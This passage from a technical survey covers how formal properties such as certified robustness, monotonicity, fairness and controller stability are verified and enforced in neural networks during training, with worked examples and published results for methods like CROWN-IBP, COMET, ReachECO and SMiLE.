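At ε = 2/255, the best methods lose about 11 points of ordinary accuracy and give proofs for about 65% of images. At 8/255, they lose about 37 points, but adversarial training also loses about 13, so the bounds do not account for the whole loss. The loss is small on handwritten digits. With ε = 0.3, Mao and colleagues obtained 98.5% ordinary and 93.8% certified accuracy using plain intervals, compared with 99.5% ordinary accuracy for ordinary training.

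Progress has been uneven, and certified accuracy at 8/255 has hardly improved since the early interval methods. Kaulen and colleagues also found that poor tuning had made older methods look worse than they were. At 2/255, they raised CROWN-IBP from 67.6% ordinary and 57.1% certified accuracy to 76.3% and 60.9%, partly by restoring a gradual shift away from the ordinary loss during training, which later work had dropped. Their tuning of SABR reached 82.0% ordinary and 64.1% certified accuracy at 2/255. They argue for comparing methods over a range of trade-offs between the two accuracies, because a comparison at a single trade-off can favour the method that suits it.

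Small differences in the table mean little. Researchers in this field commonly tune their methods on the same test images they use to report results, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability. When they tuned on separate images at 2/255, every method did worse. Melis and colleagues claim the best certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, but the retuned MTL-IBP is 2.5 points higher, and neither group compares its results with the other's. Results can also depend heavily on the setup. CC-DIST, another method with a teacher, had a published certified accuracy of 64.6% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but Melis and colleagues got 59.8% when they ran it with their own teacher and settings.

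SortNet has the highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for 8/255, at 40.4%, with 54.8% ordinary accuracy. It doesn't use ReLUs, and it limits how much its output can change when its input does.

### Larger images and networks

The same principle has produced the largest certified classifiers. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. A large enough lead for one label then proves robustness without propagating intervals. They tested networks with up to two billion weights on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories.

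These results use a different measure of change, the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. With a limit of 36/255, or about 0.14, the largest network had 57.0% ordinary and 41.2% certified accuracy. A network trained for a limit of 1 had 41.0% ordinary and 22.4% certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a network with 256 million weights reached 85.0% ordinary and 73.2% certified accuracy with the 36/255 limit.

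The CIFAR-10 figures are not directly comparable with those in the table. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives an L2 distance of about 0.43, three times the limit of 36/255. But that limit allows a single value to change by 36/255, which the table's limits do not.

Size also explains only part of the ImageNet result. An earlier network, BRONet, reached 40.7% certified accuracy at the smaller limit with 86 million weights and additional computer-generated training images. Without such images, which Hu and colleagues did not use for ImageNet, BRONet reached 37.6%.

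### Images outside the test set

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a certified accuracy of 65.1% means that a verifier proved robustness for about 6,510 of them. Each proof covers every permitted change to one image, so it does not cover a new photograph unless that photograph lies within ε of the certified one. If new photographs resemble the test set, we can expect the network to be correct and provably robust on roughly the same share of them, but this is a statistical estimate. Proving robustness for a particular new image requires running the verifier on it. Even then, the proof shows only that the network's label is stable, because the correct label is not yet known.

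Broader specifications are hard to write for images. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a specification should cover the inputs the network will receive in use, but that these inputs usually have no precise mathematical definition. Engineers therefore approximate them with small regions around known examples. The ACAS Xu properties avoid this problem because distances, angles and speeds have a clear meaning, so engineers can define the whole region in which a rule must hold.

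## How are properties enforced that involve more than one run of the network?

Some rules compare two runs of a network. For example, a lender may require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score if everything else stays the same, which can't be checked from one score alone. Other rules concern controllers, where each output affects the next input, so a steering command that looks harmless may lead to a collision ten steps later. In both cases, enforcement methods first turn the rule into one that a verifier can check on single inputs or sets of inputs, and can then use the same loops and penalties as for other properties.

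### Two copies of one network

Suppose the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(x − 0.5), which has one weight w, must never decrease as x increases from 0 to 1. With w = 2, f(0.5) = 0.5 and f(1) = 0, so the pair of inputs (0.5, 1) is a counterexample, although neither output violates the property on its own.

To find such pairs, a verifier can examine a larger network that contains two copies of f with the same weights. One copy receives x, the other receives x′, and a final unit outputs f(x) − f(x′). The rule then becomes a property of a single run of the larger network, namely that the output is at most 0 whenever x ≤ x′. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) calls this a product network, after a construction that compares two runs of a computer program.

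The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs the verifier may have to split. In the example, each copy has one undecided unit, which gives four cases. The condition x ≤ x′ rules out the case where x is above 0.5 and x′ is below it. If both are below 0.5, the output is x − x′, which is never positive. In the other two cases, the output is at most 0.5(w − 1), which it reaches at x = 0.5 and x′ = 1. The function is therefore non-decreasing exactly when w ≤ 1.

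### Raising a penalty until the verifier accepts

For monotonicity there is a way to avoid the second copy. A function is non-decreasing in some feature if its slope in that feature is never negative, and the slope depends on only one input. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, use this to check networks with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σ aᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

The slope in feature ℓ is the sum of aᵢwᵢℓ over the active units. A mixed-integer program with one 0-or-1 variable per unit finds the lowest slope in the input region. It can stop once it has proved that the slope can't be negative. In the one-weight network, the slope is 1 below x = 0.5 and 1 − w above it, so the check again gives w ≤ 1.

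Liu and colleagues train the network to minimise the usual loss plus λ times a penalty. The penalty is the average squared size of the negative slopes at 1,024 random inputs. They then check the network with a verifier. If the check fails, they multiply λ by 10 and train again.

Suppose the one-weight network has a single training example, with target f(1) = 0. Half of the inputs between 0 and 1 have slope 1 − w, so training minimises (1 − 0.5w)² + λ(w − 1)²/2. With λ = 1, 10 and 100, the best w is about 1.333, 1.048 and 1.005. It never reaches 1, because a squared penalty hardly punishes very small violations. Liu and colleagues observed the same thing in real networks, whose lowest slope always ended slightly below zero, and added a small margin. If the penalty in the example demands a slope of at least 0.01, then λ = 100 gives w ≈ 0.995, which the verifier accepts. (The formula printed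 in the paper has the margin on the wrong side, where it would tolerate slightly negative slopes.)

For deeper networks, the program would need too many 0-or-1 variables. Liu and colleagues therefore cut the network into blocks of two layers and require each block to be monotone, which makes the whole network monotone. A monotone network can contain blocks that aren't monotone, and the check would reject such a network, but the penalty trains every block to pass. Checking a block with 100 units in its first layer took less than four seconds on a computer with 48 cores.

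The table compares the method with two kinds of network that are monotone by design. The first allows only non-negative weights, and the second, the deep lattice network, is built from interpolated lookup tables. The COMPAS data cover 6,172 people arrested in Florida. The network predicts whether someone will reoffend within two years, and the predicted risk must not fall as the number of earlier offences rises. The other tasks are predicting loan defaults, chest disease and the number of comments on a blog post.

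| Method | COMPAS, accuracy | Loans, accuracy | Chest X-rays, accuracy | Blog, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights | 67.3% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 0.168 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 65.4% | 0.161 |
| Liu and colleagues | 68.8% | 65.2% | 66.3% | 0.158 |

The gains are small, and on the X-rays they depend on training the image-processing layers too, which was not possible with the deep lattice network. When Liu and colleagues froze those layers, their network's accuracy fell to 62.3%. The comparison includes no unconstrained network, so it doesn't show how much requiring monotonicity reduces accuracy. A verifier allows more freedom than a rule about the signs of weights. In one of the certified networks, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from monotone features to the output had a negative product of weights, so a check of signs alone would have rejected the network.

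### Correcting each prediction

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, use a solver both while the network is in use and during training. Their tool, COMET, can leave a faulty network as it is and replace each prediction f(x) with

the largest f(x′) over all x′ ≤ x,

where only the monotone features may differ between x′ and x. This upper envelope is monotone whatever f is, because raising x only adds candidates for the maximum. The lower envelope takes the smallest f(x′) over all x′ ≥ x. In the one-weight network with w = 2, the upper envelope climbs to 0.5 and stays there, which seems a reasonable correction. The lower envelope is 0 everywhere, because f(1) = 0. COMET uses whichever envelope fits the training data better.

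Searching for the worst pair of inputs took 48 minutes for a single feature in a network that predicts cars' fuel economy. At prediction time, one input of the pair is already known, and the search takes a few seconds at most. That delay may be acceptable for a loan decision but not for steering a vehicle, and it grows with the size of the network. In Francobaldi's terms, this method is guaranteed enforcement, provided the solver finds the true maximum every time.

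COMET can also retrain the network. For each training example, it finds the inputs that determine the two envelopes' values at that example. In regression, it labels all three points with the average of their current predictions. In the one-weight network, these inputs are 0.5 and 1 for the example x = 0.75. The network predicts 0.25 at 0.75, 0.5 at 0.5 and 0 at 1, so all three points get the label 0.25. Fitting only these points gives w = 1.6, and the next round gives 1.36. Each round removes 40% of the remaining excess over 1, so w never reaches 1. On real data, retraining reduced the number of test counterexamples by 62% on average, but removed them all only in some cases. Retraining alone therefore doesn't enforce monotonicity, so Sivaraman and colleagues combine it with the envelope.

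On the fuel-economy data, with three monotone features, the original network had a mean squared error of 9.33. Applying the envelope alone raised the error to 9.63, while retraining and then applying the envelope lowered it to 8.81. These differences are smaller than the variation between test runs. On the house-price data, where the predicted price must fall as the crime rate rises, using both steps reduced the error from 14.4 to 11.1. A true rule can thus improve predictions, because it stops the network from fitting noise.

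### Fairness between similar people

Khedr and Shoukry apply the product network to a fairness rule that requires the same decision for any two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as race. Their sound and complete verifier, PeregriNN, uses the triangle relaxation to search for a pair that breaks the rule.

Khedr and Shoukry also add a fairness term to the training loss and compare two versions. The local version resembles certified training for images and bounds the worst loss for people similar to each training example. The global version bounds |f(x) − f(x′)| with the product network and doesn't depend on the training examples. The networks have two hidden layers of 20 or 30 units each. The table gives test accuracy followed by the certified share. To compute this share, they divide the input space by the values of the categorical features and count the parts in which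 the verifier finds no counterexample.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Global version | Local version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 84.6 / 1.8 | 82.3 / 97.9 | 83.3 / 95.3 |
| German (credit) | 75.3 / 14.8 | 72.7 / 92.6 | 69.7 / 82.7 |
| COMPAS | 68.3 / 47.2 | 65.1 / 100 | 63.8 / 100 |
| Law School | 87.6 / 34.2 | 84.9 / 70.1 | 86.7 / 86.5 |

Only the COMPAS networks satisfy the rule everywhere. The others still violate it, but in fewer parts of the input space. Each part counts equally, regardless of how many people fall into it.

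A weakness of the global version is only partly visible in the results. In deriving the bound, Khedr and Shoukry drop the condition that the two people be similar. The bound therefore covers the difference between any two people, and it can reach zero only if the network gives everyone the same output. Their theorem that a bound of zero guarantees fairness is correct, but it applies only to such networks. For any useful network, the proof has to come from the verifier after training. The loss term can still help at the small weightings they used, from 0.005 to 0.1, because it makes the network's output change less as the input changes. They also monitored how many people received a positive decision, since a network that refuses everyone also satisfies the fairness property.

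A second rule in the same experiments also treats people as similar if their numerical features differ slightly. On Adult, the global version reached a certified share of 100% for this rule, with 82.3% accuracy. But if people aged 30 and 31 must get the same decision, and so must people aged 31 and 32, and so on, then age can't affect the decision. Wherever the numerical features can vary in steps this small, a network that satisfies the rule must ignore them.

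The certified share is much higher when this rule is checked only near the training examples. For five versions of the rule with different limits on similarity, it was between 81% and 100% near the examples but between 6% and 66% over the whole input space. Pairs of inputs near a decision boundary break the rule, and most of the boundary lies away from the examples.

### Lyapunov functions

A controller reads the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, and chooses an action. The action changes the state, and the controller runs again. Rules for controllers therefore concern whole sequences of states. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the temporal logics that express such rules with words like "always", "eventually" and "until". A verifier can't check every sequence individually, because there are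 infinitely many and they may never end.

For stability, the rule that a system must return to a target state, control engineers have long used a Lyapunov function. This is a quantity V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. Energy plays this role for a pendulum with friction. If the state x changes at the rate dx/dt = g(x, u(x)) under the controller u, the conditions for a target at 0 are

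V(0) = 0, and for all x ≠ 0: V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x)·g(x, u(x)) < 0.

The last expression is the rate at which V changes. Each condition concerns one state at a time, so a verifier can look for a single state that breaks it.

The system dx/dt = x + u has one state variable, x, and drifts away from 0 when u = 0. Suppose the controller is u = −kx and V(x) = x². Then V changes at the rate 2x(x − kx) = 2(1 − k)x². With k = 0.5, V rises at every x except 0, so every such x is a counterexample. With any k above 1, V falls at every x except 0, and the system returns to 0 from every starting point.

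### Training a controller together with its proof

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, train the controller and V together. V is a network with smooth units, because the conditions involve its derivatives and a ReLU has none at its kink. The controller starts from a standard solution for a linear approximation of the system and is almost always linear itself. Gradient descent then lowers the average over sampled states of

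max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, rate of change of V at x) + V(0)².

A second program, called the falsifier, searches for states that break the conditions and adds them to the training samples. In this report's terms it is a verifier, because it can also prove that no such states exist. It uses dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear formulas over real numbers. dReal is reliable when it reports that a formula has no solution, but a solution it reports may satisfy only a slightly altered formula. These false alarms do no harm because they only become extra training samples.

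The check leaves out a tiny ball around the target, where rounding errors would dominate, so it shows that the system returns to the target's immediate neighbourhood, not that it settles exactly there. The guarantee covers only a region of attraction, such as all states with V(x) ≤ β, if this set lies entirely inside the region that the solver examined. A trajectory that starts in this set can't leave it, because V would have to rise. A trajectory that starts elsewhere in the examined region might leave that region while V is still falling. Chang and colleagues add a term to the loss that enlarges the region of attraction. They tested the method on landing a drone, steering a wheeled vehicle along a path and balancing jointed robots, and report much larger proved regions than those from linear control or polynomial Lyapunov functions.

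This loop isn't guaranteed to end. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) proves termination for a narrower problem, in which the controller is fixed and the system consists of linear pieces. The learner solves a convex problem, and each counterexample removes part of the set of candidate functions. After finitely many rounds, the method either finds a Lyapunov function or proves that the chosen family contains none. This is verification rather than enforcement, because the controller doesn't change.

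Later work replaced the SMT solver with tools developed for image classifiers. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Lujie Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses gradient-based attacks to search for counterexamples during training and runs a branch-and-bound verifier at the end. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (Zhouxing Shi and colleagues, 2024) puts guaranteed bounds into the training loss and keeps splitting the regions where the bounds are worst, much as ART does.

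Other designs leave the verifier less to check. Some networks for V are positive by construction, so the verifier only has to check V's rate of change. *PolarNet* (2026) also ensures that V is flat nowhere except at the target. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses monotone networks for barrier certificates, which are related functions used to prove that a system never enters an unsafe region.

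### What the proof assumes about the machine

All these proofs are about equations of motion, which Chang and colleagues assume are known. If the one-variable system really drifts at the rate 1.5x instead of x, a controller with k = 1.2 still passes the check, but x grows at the rate 0.3x and never returns to 0. The verifier's result is still correct for the system it was given.

*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) fits a network to measurements of how a machine with unknown equations moves, then runs the learner and the SMT solver on this fitted model. A proof about the model applies to the machine only if it also allows for the model's largest possible error, for example by requiring V to fall by more than that error could add.

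### Repairing a controller that fails verification

Kresse and colleagues address a different kind of rule, that the system must never enter an unsafe state. Repairing the action taken just before the violation may be too late. In their car-following task, suppose a car is 15 metres behind another and closing at 60 metres per second. Full braking in their model reduces the closing speed by 100 metres per second every second, so the car needs 60²/200 = 18 metres to stop closing, and a collision is already unavoidable. Braking a tenth of a second earlier, at 21 metres, would have prevented it, so the repair has to change the action chosen then.

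Their method, ReachECO, repairs controllers that assign one action to each cell of the state space. The verifier encloses the starting states in boxes, moves each box forward by one control step according to the equations of motion, and encloses the results in new boxes. It also checks the states the system passes through between steps. It returns the boxes from which the next step might enter the unsafe set or a region already known to be lost. Each returned box is a set of possible counterexamples, some or all of which may be false alarms.

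For each returned box, ReachECO tries other actions and looks ahead for a safe continuation. If it finds none, it goes back to the preceding box and looks for a continuation one step longer. Each safe continuation it finds becomes a constraint on the actions in certain cells. Two constraints may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver chooses one action per cell that satisfies them all, preferring choices close to the original controller. Verification resumes from the earliest step the change could affect. If the boxes at one step all lie inside those of the step before, no new states can appear later, and the proof holds for all time.

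The final controller consists of the original circuit and a table of corrections, so its behaviour doesn't change outside the repaired cells. Kresse and colleagues repaired or certified nine controllers:

| Task | Controllers | Time for repair and proof | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 5 | 19 seconds on average | different action in 13% of states |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 | 0.25, 0.38 and 1.09 hours | 5, 0 and 3,309 cells |
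| Car among obstacles | 1 | 42 seconds | 39 cells |

Before repair, between 12% and 33% of simulated car-following runs ended in a collision, depending on the controller. After repair, none did, and the proof covers runs of any length. Repair took two seconds when ReachECO received the exact set of states from which a collision is unavoidable. With the same information, a loop that alternated between verification and retraining took 25 seconds and changed the controller's action in 97% of states. A similar loop for ordinary ReLU controllers took about half an hour and changed the action in 48% of states. All five controllers fine-tuned with a reward for keeping a distance, but without a verifier, still had collisions.

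In the docking task, the spacecraft's speed limit falls from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres from the dock to 0.2 at the dock. The proof follows the boxes for more than 850 one-second steps. No entry in a 2025 verification competition had certified the full set of starting states for this task, and Kresse and colleagues used a larger set. However, the competition used a conventional network, which Kresse and colleagues could not certify either. Their own controllers are easier to verify because each cell has a single action.

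The car among obstacles had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification failed at the third step. Simulated runs almost never reach several of the repaired cells. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the repair removed a rare fault or removed a false alarm by choosing actions that the verifier could handle.

These proofs also depend on the equations of motion. In the car-following model, the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed, so the certificate doesn't cover a driver who brakes suddenly. The assumed braking of 100 metres per second squared is about ten times what a road car can achieve. The docking proof assumes a spacecraft of exactly 12 kilograms. The three systems have only two to four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues consider scaling to more variables the most important remaining problem. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables,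 and looking many steps ahead takes a lot of computation.

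## Can a network be designed so that verifying it is cheap?

If each call to a verifier took an hour, a single proof at the end of training might be practical, but an enforcement loop with hundreds of calls would take weeks. One remedy is to train a network whose structure reduces the computation needed to verify it.

### Fewer ReLUs to split

A complete verifier has to split a ReLU into two cases only if the unit is active for some inputs in the set and inactive for others. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) call a unit stable if it stays in one state under every permitted change to an input. They expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all unstable.

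They therefore add a term to the training loss for each unit. If l and u are the lower and upper limits that interval arithmetic gives for the unit's input, the term is

−tanh(1 + u·l),

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The product u·l is negative when the limits have opposite signs, which is when the verifier would have to split the unit. Lowering the term pushes both limits towards the same side of zero. Interval limits are often too wide, so the term also penalises some units that are in fact stable, but it misses no unstable ones.

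In the one-weight network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between 0.2 and 1, the second unit's input ranges from −0.3 to 0.5. If training may move the kink, the new term pushes the kink from 0.5 down towards 0.2, where the unit is always active. The verifier then has no cases to split, but the graph is a straight line on this interval and can no longer rise and then fall.

Xiao and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST digits, allowing changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and using a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They first removed unnecessary weights and units, which shrinks the problems the verifier has to solve. Each row of the table adds one step to those above it.

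| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Correct and proved robust | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.2% | 19.0% | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on the size of weights | 99.0% | 82.2% | 22 s |
| + setting tiny weights to zero | 99.0% | 89.1% | 12 s |
| + removing ReLUs that rarely change state | 98.9% | 91.6% | 6.4 s |
| + stability term | 98.7% | 94.3% | 0.5 s |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a limit of an hour each, while the others cover 10,000 images, with a limit of two minutes each. Even so, the simple penalty on weights clearly saved the most time. Adding the stability term then made verification 13 times as fast. For larger changes to the pixels, the speed-up was at least fourfold, and accuracy fell by less than half a point. Emphasizing the stability term more made verification 65 times as fast but lowered accuracy by a full point.

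The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10 photographs, at 1.6 to 3.7 times. With changes of up to 8/255, the term raised the share of images proved robust from 7.1% to 20.3%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 50.7% to 40.5% and the share of images that withstood an attack fell from 31.3% to 26.8%. The verifier evidently finished more proofs within its two-minute limit, although the network had probably become less robust.

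Verification still gets slower as the network grows. On MNIST with changes of up to 0.3, Xiao and colleagues proved robustness for 80.7% of images with their small network but only 59.6% with a larger one, which had slightly higher ordinary accuracy.

### Leaving the large part out of the proof

Francobaldi and Lombardi (2024), in *SMLE*, propose an architecture in which the cost of a check doesn't depend on the size of the main network. Francobaldi develops it further in his thesis under the spelling SMiLE, for "safe machine learning via embedded overapproximation". The network computes its output in four steps:

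1. A network of any size, the backbone, turns the input x into a vector of numbers z.
2. Two simple models compute a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x) for each number in z.
3. A clipping step moves any number outside its limits to the nearer limit.
4. A linear layer g computes the output from the clipped vector.

Gradient descent trains all these parts together. The verifier ignores the backbone and asks

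is there an x with Q(x), and a vector v between l(x) and u(x), such that not R(g(v))?

If the verifier rules out a violation for every vector between the limits, the property holds for the whole network, because clipping keeps the backbone's output within those limits. Bound propagation computes its limits from the weights of every layer. SMiLE imposes limits on the backbone's output instead, so the verifier doesn't need to analyse the backbone. If the limit models are linear and the property consists of linear inequalities, the check takes polynomial time.

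Clipping can make the network less accurate, so if the property covers only some inputs, a switch can send the others to a second output layer that has no clipping.

### False counterexamples

The verifier ignores the backbone, so it may find a vector that breaks the rule but that the network never computes. Suppose the backbone consists of the two units of the one-weight network, z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5). The last layer computes z₁ − 2z₂, and the output must be at least 0.1 for x in [0.2, 1]. Let the limits be constant, keeping z₁ between 0.2 and 1 and z₂ between 0 and 0.5. These limits never clip anything, but they let the verifier combine z₁ = 0.2 with z₂ = 0.5, which gives −0.8. If it reports this vector for x = 0.2, the counterexample is false, because the network's output there is 0.2.

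The loop has to correct false counterexamples too, because the proof must cover every vector within the limits. The smallest change to the last layer's two weights and bias that fixes this vector raises f(1) from 0 to about 1.01, far more than the 0.1 the property requires.

Linear limits work better here. Let both limits for z₁ be x, and let z₂ have the lower limit 0 and the upper limit 0.625(x − 0.2), which is the upper line from the triangle relaxation. The worst vector is now the one the network computes at x = 1, and the smallest correction raises f(1) to exactly 0.1.

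Training can also satisfy the property by narrowing the limits. With constant limits of 0 and 0.05 for z₂, the verifier accepts the original last layer, but clipping then raises f(1) to 0.9.

### The loop for single inputs

Francobaldi and Lombardi alternate training with corrections to the last layer. After each step of gradient descent, the program does the following:

1. A solver searches for an input and a vector within its limits that break the property. It looks for the pair whose output would need the largest shift to become acceptable.
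2. If there is such a pair, the program adds its vector to a short list and drops the oldest entry if the list is full.
3. A second solver finds the smallest change to the last layer, measured by the sum of squared changes, that satisfies the property for every vector on the list.

The third step is much easier than repairing an earlier layer, which Goldberger and colleagues may have to do. The stored vectors are fixed and no ReLUs follow the last layer, so the output is linear in the unknown weights. For linear rules, finding the smallest change means solving a quadratic program, which takes polynomial time.

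The next gradient step may undo the correction, so after training the program repeats the three steps without gradient steps until the solver proves that no counterexample is left or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds. If it reaches that limit, the solver can still give an upper bound on the worst violation.

Francobaldi and Lombardi have not proved that this loop always ends. They also leave a full treatment of rounding errors to future work so, as with Reluplex, the program's proofs are not quite mathematical proofs.

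### Results for single inputs

Francobaldi compared SMiLE with two simpler methods. The first changes the training labels to obey the rule and then trains as usual, which does not guarantee that the network will obey it. The second trains as usual and guarantees the rule by moving each forbidden output to the nearest allowed one when the network is in use.

The tasks fell into three groups. In the first, networks learned nine artificial functions with two to eight inputs, each under six random linear rules. In the second, they predicted the next four values of 25 real time series, and consecutive predictions were not allowed to differ by more than a set amount. In the third, they assigned several labels at once to examples from five datasets, and certain pairs of labels were not allowed to occur together. SMiLE ended with a proof in all 144 combinations of task and rule.

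R² measures accuracy on the first two groups, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means doing no better than always predicting the average. SMiLE averaged about 0.82 on the artificial functions and about 0.96 on the time series, where the other methods also averaged above 0.95. A recurrent backbone, which reads the series one value at a time, scored 0.950, compared with 0.958 for an ordinary one. Francobaldi calls SMiLE's accuracy competitive, while the 2024 paper describes it as slightly below that of the simpler methods.

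Both simpler methods had a serious weakness. For the hardest rules on the artificial functions, networks trained on corrected labels broke the rule on almost 20% of test examples on average, and on more than half in the worst cases. Correcting each output worked well for linear rules but was slow for forbidden label pairs, because finding the nearest allowed combination is a hard problem. Predictions with output correction took up to 8,192 times as long as with a plain network, compared with about twice as long for SMiLE.

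Francobaldi also measured how often the verifier's counterexamples were false. He trained networks on one artificial function without enforcing any rule, then checked ten rules on each network. On average, 15% of the counterexamples were false. During this training the limits moved apart, because wide limits leave the backbone free to fit the data. Penalising wide limits brought the share of false counterexamples below 2% without noticeably harming accuracy. The share is probably higher late in enforcement, when few real violations remain, and once the network itself satisfies the rule, every further counterexample is false.

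In the same experiment, the simplified check always finished within the 300 seconds allowed, and its running time didn't grow with the size of the backbone. An exact check of an ordinary network often ran out of time. An exact check of the whole SMiLE network, including clipping, usually did better, but it often found no solution when the backbone was large and the limits were nonlinear.

These timeouts are weaker evidence than they seem for Francobaldi's claim that enforcing even simple properties in ordinary networks is infeasible. The largest backbone in the test had only 72 ReLUs, and specialised verifiers have proved properties of ACAS Xu networks with 300. He used Gurobi, a general-purpose optimiser, to find the worst violation rather than any violation.

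### The loop for pairs of inputs

If a property compares two inputs, a counterexample consists of both inputs and, for each input, a vector within its limits. Correcting only the last layer no longer works, because the verifier can choose vectors at opposite ends of their ranges, and the last layer can give them similar outputs only if it is nearly constant. Francobaldi therefore also lets the correction change the two limit models, so it can narrow the ranges.

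Finding the smallest such change exactly proved intractable, partly because the limits and the last layer's weights are both unknown and are multiplied together. Francobaldi instead uses gradient descent with a penalty whose weight grows while the violation lasts. During the main training, this penalty is part of the ordinary loss, and the solver looks for a new counterexample only after the network has resolved the current one. The method makes separate corrections only at the end.

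The search can stop at the first counterexample it finds, so only the final proof requires a complete search. If the solver has neither found a counterexample nor proved that none exists after two seconds, the program doubles the time limit and lets the solver continue, up to a maximum number of extensions.

Another difficulty is that the two inputs may be identical, in which case the verifier can choose two different vectors for the same input. Under an exact monotonicity rule, every vector within the limits would have to give the same output, so the backbone would have no influence. Francobaldi therefore allows the output to fall as the input rises, but never by more than a small tolerance ε below its value at any lower input. He does not list ε among his training settings, so it is hard to judge how close to monotone the networks are.

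The same reasoning applies to robustness and fairness rules that allow two outputs to differ by at most ε. Once the verifier accepts the network, the backbone can move the output by at most ε from the value the last layer would compute from the lower limits alone.

### Results for pairs of inputs

For monotonicity, Francobaldi used nine wavy functions of one variable. The trained networks followed each function where it rose and flattened out where it fell. R² was between 0.91 and 0.99, with the lowest value on the function that violated monotonicity most. The test included no competing method.

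The robustness task was to tell zeros from other digits in MNIST images. SMiLE had to ensure that the classifier's score changed by at most ε whenever each pixel changed by at most δ. A positive score means the image is classified as a zero. Since this bound holds for all images, a score more than ε away from 0 proves that no permitted change can alter the label. The table gives ordinary accuracy, accuracy under attack and the share of images both correctly classified and certified, in per cent, for 1,000 test images.

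| Training | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6 / 99.5 / 0 | 99.6 / 90.4 / 0 | 99.6 / 66.8 / 0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 100 / 99.9 / 99.9 | 99.7 / 99.4 / 99.2 | 99.6 / 99.3 / 99.0 |
| SMiLE, ε = 1.25 | 98.8 / 98.4 / 97.4 | 98.5 / 96.6 / 94.6 | 97.2 / 93.1 / 90.6 |

CROWN-IBP was more accurate on every measure, but its task is easier, because it targets robustness only around the training images, while SMiLE enforces its rule on every possible input. Even so, SMiLE's 90.6% at δ = 0.1 is poor. About one in ten MNIST digits is a zero, so a classifier that always answered "not zero" would be right on about 90% of images, and no attack could change its answer.

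The backbone, a convolutional network with several layers, also contributes little here. The limit models in this experiment are linear, so every score lies within ε of a linear function of the pixels. If a score is far enough from 0 to be certified, the linear function has the same sign. A linear classifier would therefore agree with every certified label, and the backbone can change only labels that come with a warning.

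SMiLE's advantage is speed. Predicting and certifying took 0.03 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for CROWN-IBP, because SMiLE only has to compare the score with ε, while CROWN-IBP has to run its verifier on each image. Training SMiLE took 7,717 seconds, about half as long as CROWN-IBP but 57 times as long as ordinary training.

The fairness tests used data on reoffending, law-school admissions and crime rates. The rule was that changing only the entry for race must not change the output by more than ε. SMiLE was more accurate than Khedr and Shoukry's CertiFair, and its outputs generally changed less when race changed. It also proved that its limit held for all inputs, which CertiFair did not. However, a network that doesn't receive race as an input satisfies the rule exactly, without any verifier, and Francobaldi did not include such a network in the comparison.

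### Setting the last layer with a constraint solver

*DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) also concentrates the enforcement in the last layer. A solver sets that layer's weights, and gradient descent trains the earlier layers. The method extends an earlier one that trains linear models by constraint solving. The solver looks for weights that satisfy the rule for every possible input, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the training data. To handle deeper networks, *DeepSaDe* propagates constraints through the layers, which gives the solver the values that can reach the last layer.

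SMiLE's solver corrects the last layer for a few stored vectors, and a separate search then checks the rest. DeepSaDe's solver must choose weights that work for the whole range of values from the start. Both methods depend on how tightly that range encloses the values the earlier layers actually compute.

Goyal and colleagues report that DeepSaDe can enforce many kinds of constraint on various learning tasks. Francobaldi lists it as able to guarantee any single-input property in any network, which makes it one of the closest alternatives to SMiLE. He does not compare the two in his experiments.

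## When can a property be guaranteed without repeated calls to a verifier?

SMiLE reduces the computation each verifier call needs, but it still needs a long series of calls. Other methods avoid searching for counterexamples by building the property into the network's structure, correcting each output as the network computes it, or turning the conditions on the weights into a linear program. Each of these approaches works only for certain properties.

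### Monotone by construction

If a network has no negative weights and its activation functions never decrease, its output never decreases when an input rises. When one input rises and the others stay fixed, no weighted sum in the first layer falls, because the weights are non-negative. The activation functions never decrease, so no unit's output falls either. The second layer therefore receives inputs at least as large as before, and the same argument applies to each later layer up to the output. This proof holds for any non-negative weights and any biases, so there is no need to run a verifier on the trained network to check this property.

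The idea goes back to at least 1993, when Norman Archer and Shouhong Wang trained classifiers under monotonicity constraints. Joseph Sill's monotonic networks of 1997 use groups of linear functions with positive slopes, take the largest value in each group, and output the smallest of those values.

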